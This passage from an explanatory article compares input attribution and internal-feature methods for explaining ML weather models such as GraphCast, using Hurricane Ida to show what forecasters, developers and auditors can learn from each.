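Researchers can also check some properties of attribution methods. For example, the scores from Integrated Gradients should add up to the total change from the baseline prediction. In nine test cases with 64 steps along the path, Koprolin and colleagues found mismatches between 0.02 and 3 per cent. They also replaced all of Aurora's weights with random numbers, which should destroy any pattern the model has learned. The maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE became nearly uniform in all 15 runs. Saliency maps did so in ten runs and kept less than 0.1 per cent of their original strength on average.

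These are minimum requirements, as Koprolin and colleagues say. A network with random weights may hardly respond to its inputs, which would make any attribution map nearly flat. Attributions can also add up correctly even if the baseline was a poor choice. Yang and colleagues list the lack of known correct explanations as an unsolved problem for the field. One way around this is to use a system with known equations, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* does with Lorenz-63, a set of three equations for simplified convection.

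Internal methods have fewer agreed tests than input attribution. Neither a good reconstruction nor a successful ablation shows that a feature's label is correct, and there is still no standard test of whether a feature correctly explains a weather forecast. Until there is one, attribution is the safer choice for routine use because its limits are better known.

The philosophers of science Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model cannot by itself support a claim about the real world. It can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs outside evidence. Their argument covers input attribution and some methods that use internal states. If a GraphCast feature suggested a new precursor of hurricanes, meteorologists would still have to look for it in observations.

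*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explaining models after training, arguing that critics often judge these methods only by how faithfully they describe the trained model, when scientists may want to understand the phenomenon itself. This defence assumes that the model approximates the real relationship well, which is reasonable for a six-hour forecast of ordinary weather but much less safe for a record-breaking storm.

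### Hurricane Ida for three kinds of user

The value of each approach depends on who wants the explanation, as GraphCast's four-day forecast of Hurricane Ida in 2021 shows. For the seven storms that Gu and Last examined, forecast pressures stayed close to ERA5 for the first two days, then lagged behind it as the storms intensified.

A forecaster would probably learn more from attribution than from internal features. Suppose a saliency map showed that Ida's forecast pressure would fall by 0.5 hPa for every extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air over the northwestern Caribbean. If a weather balloon then measured 2 g/kg more moisture there than the model's input had, the forecaster could expect a storm about 1 hPa deeper. GraphCast's tendency to make such storms too weak would be visible in its past errors, though not in the map. The internal cyclone feature shows that the network has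 detected a hurricane, which is already obvious from the forecast map. Amplifying other features can deepen the storm, but a simple bias correction of the pressure works about as well.

A developer who wants to know why the storm is too weak could use attribution to check whether the forecast depends too little on an input that should matter, such as low-level humidity. In the internal experiments, the cyclone feature was much stronger when GraphCast received ERA5 weather at every step. Layer 8 can therefore represent a stronger Ida than the one GraphCast predicted, so the developer can also look for the fault in how the storm grows from one step to the next. A simpler check would be to start a single step from ERA5 every six hours and measure how much of the deepening each one misses. Neither the feature nor the attribution map would show the developer how to change the training.

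An auditor, perhaps working for an insurer or a disaster agency, needs to know whether GraphCast will be reliable for storms it hasn't been tested on. Attribution could expose an implausible dependence, such as a large immediate effect on Ida from weather over Australia. Feature edits can go further by showing that certain directions inside the model influence the storm's depth. But the edits rely on seven main test storms, one dictionary and labels based on statistical association, so they cannot establish that GraphCast intensifies hurricanes for the right physical reasons. An auditor would learn more by combining them with behavioural tests on storms outside the training period.

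Gu and Last warn that people with access to a model's internals could also use the same interventions to distort operational forecasts. Someone who controlled the running model could weaken a forecast storm like Ida without changing the input data, and an attribution map from the published weights would look normal. An auditor could detect this by running a clean copy of the model on the same inputs and comparing the two forecasts.
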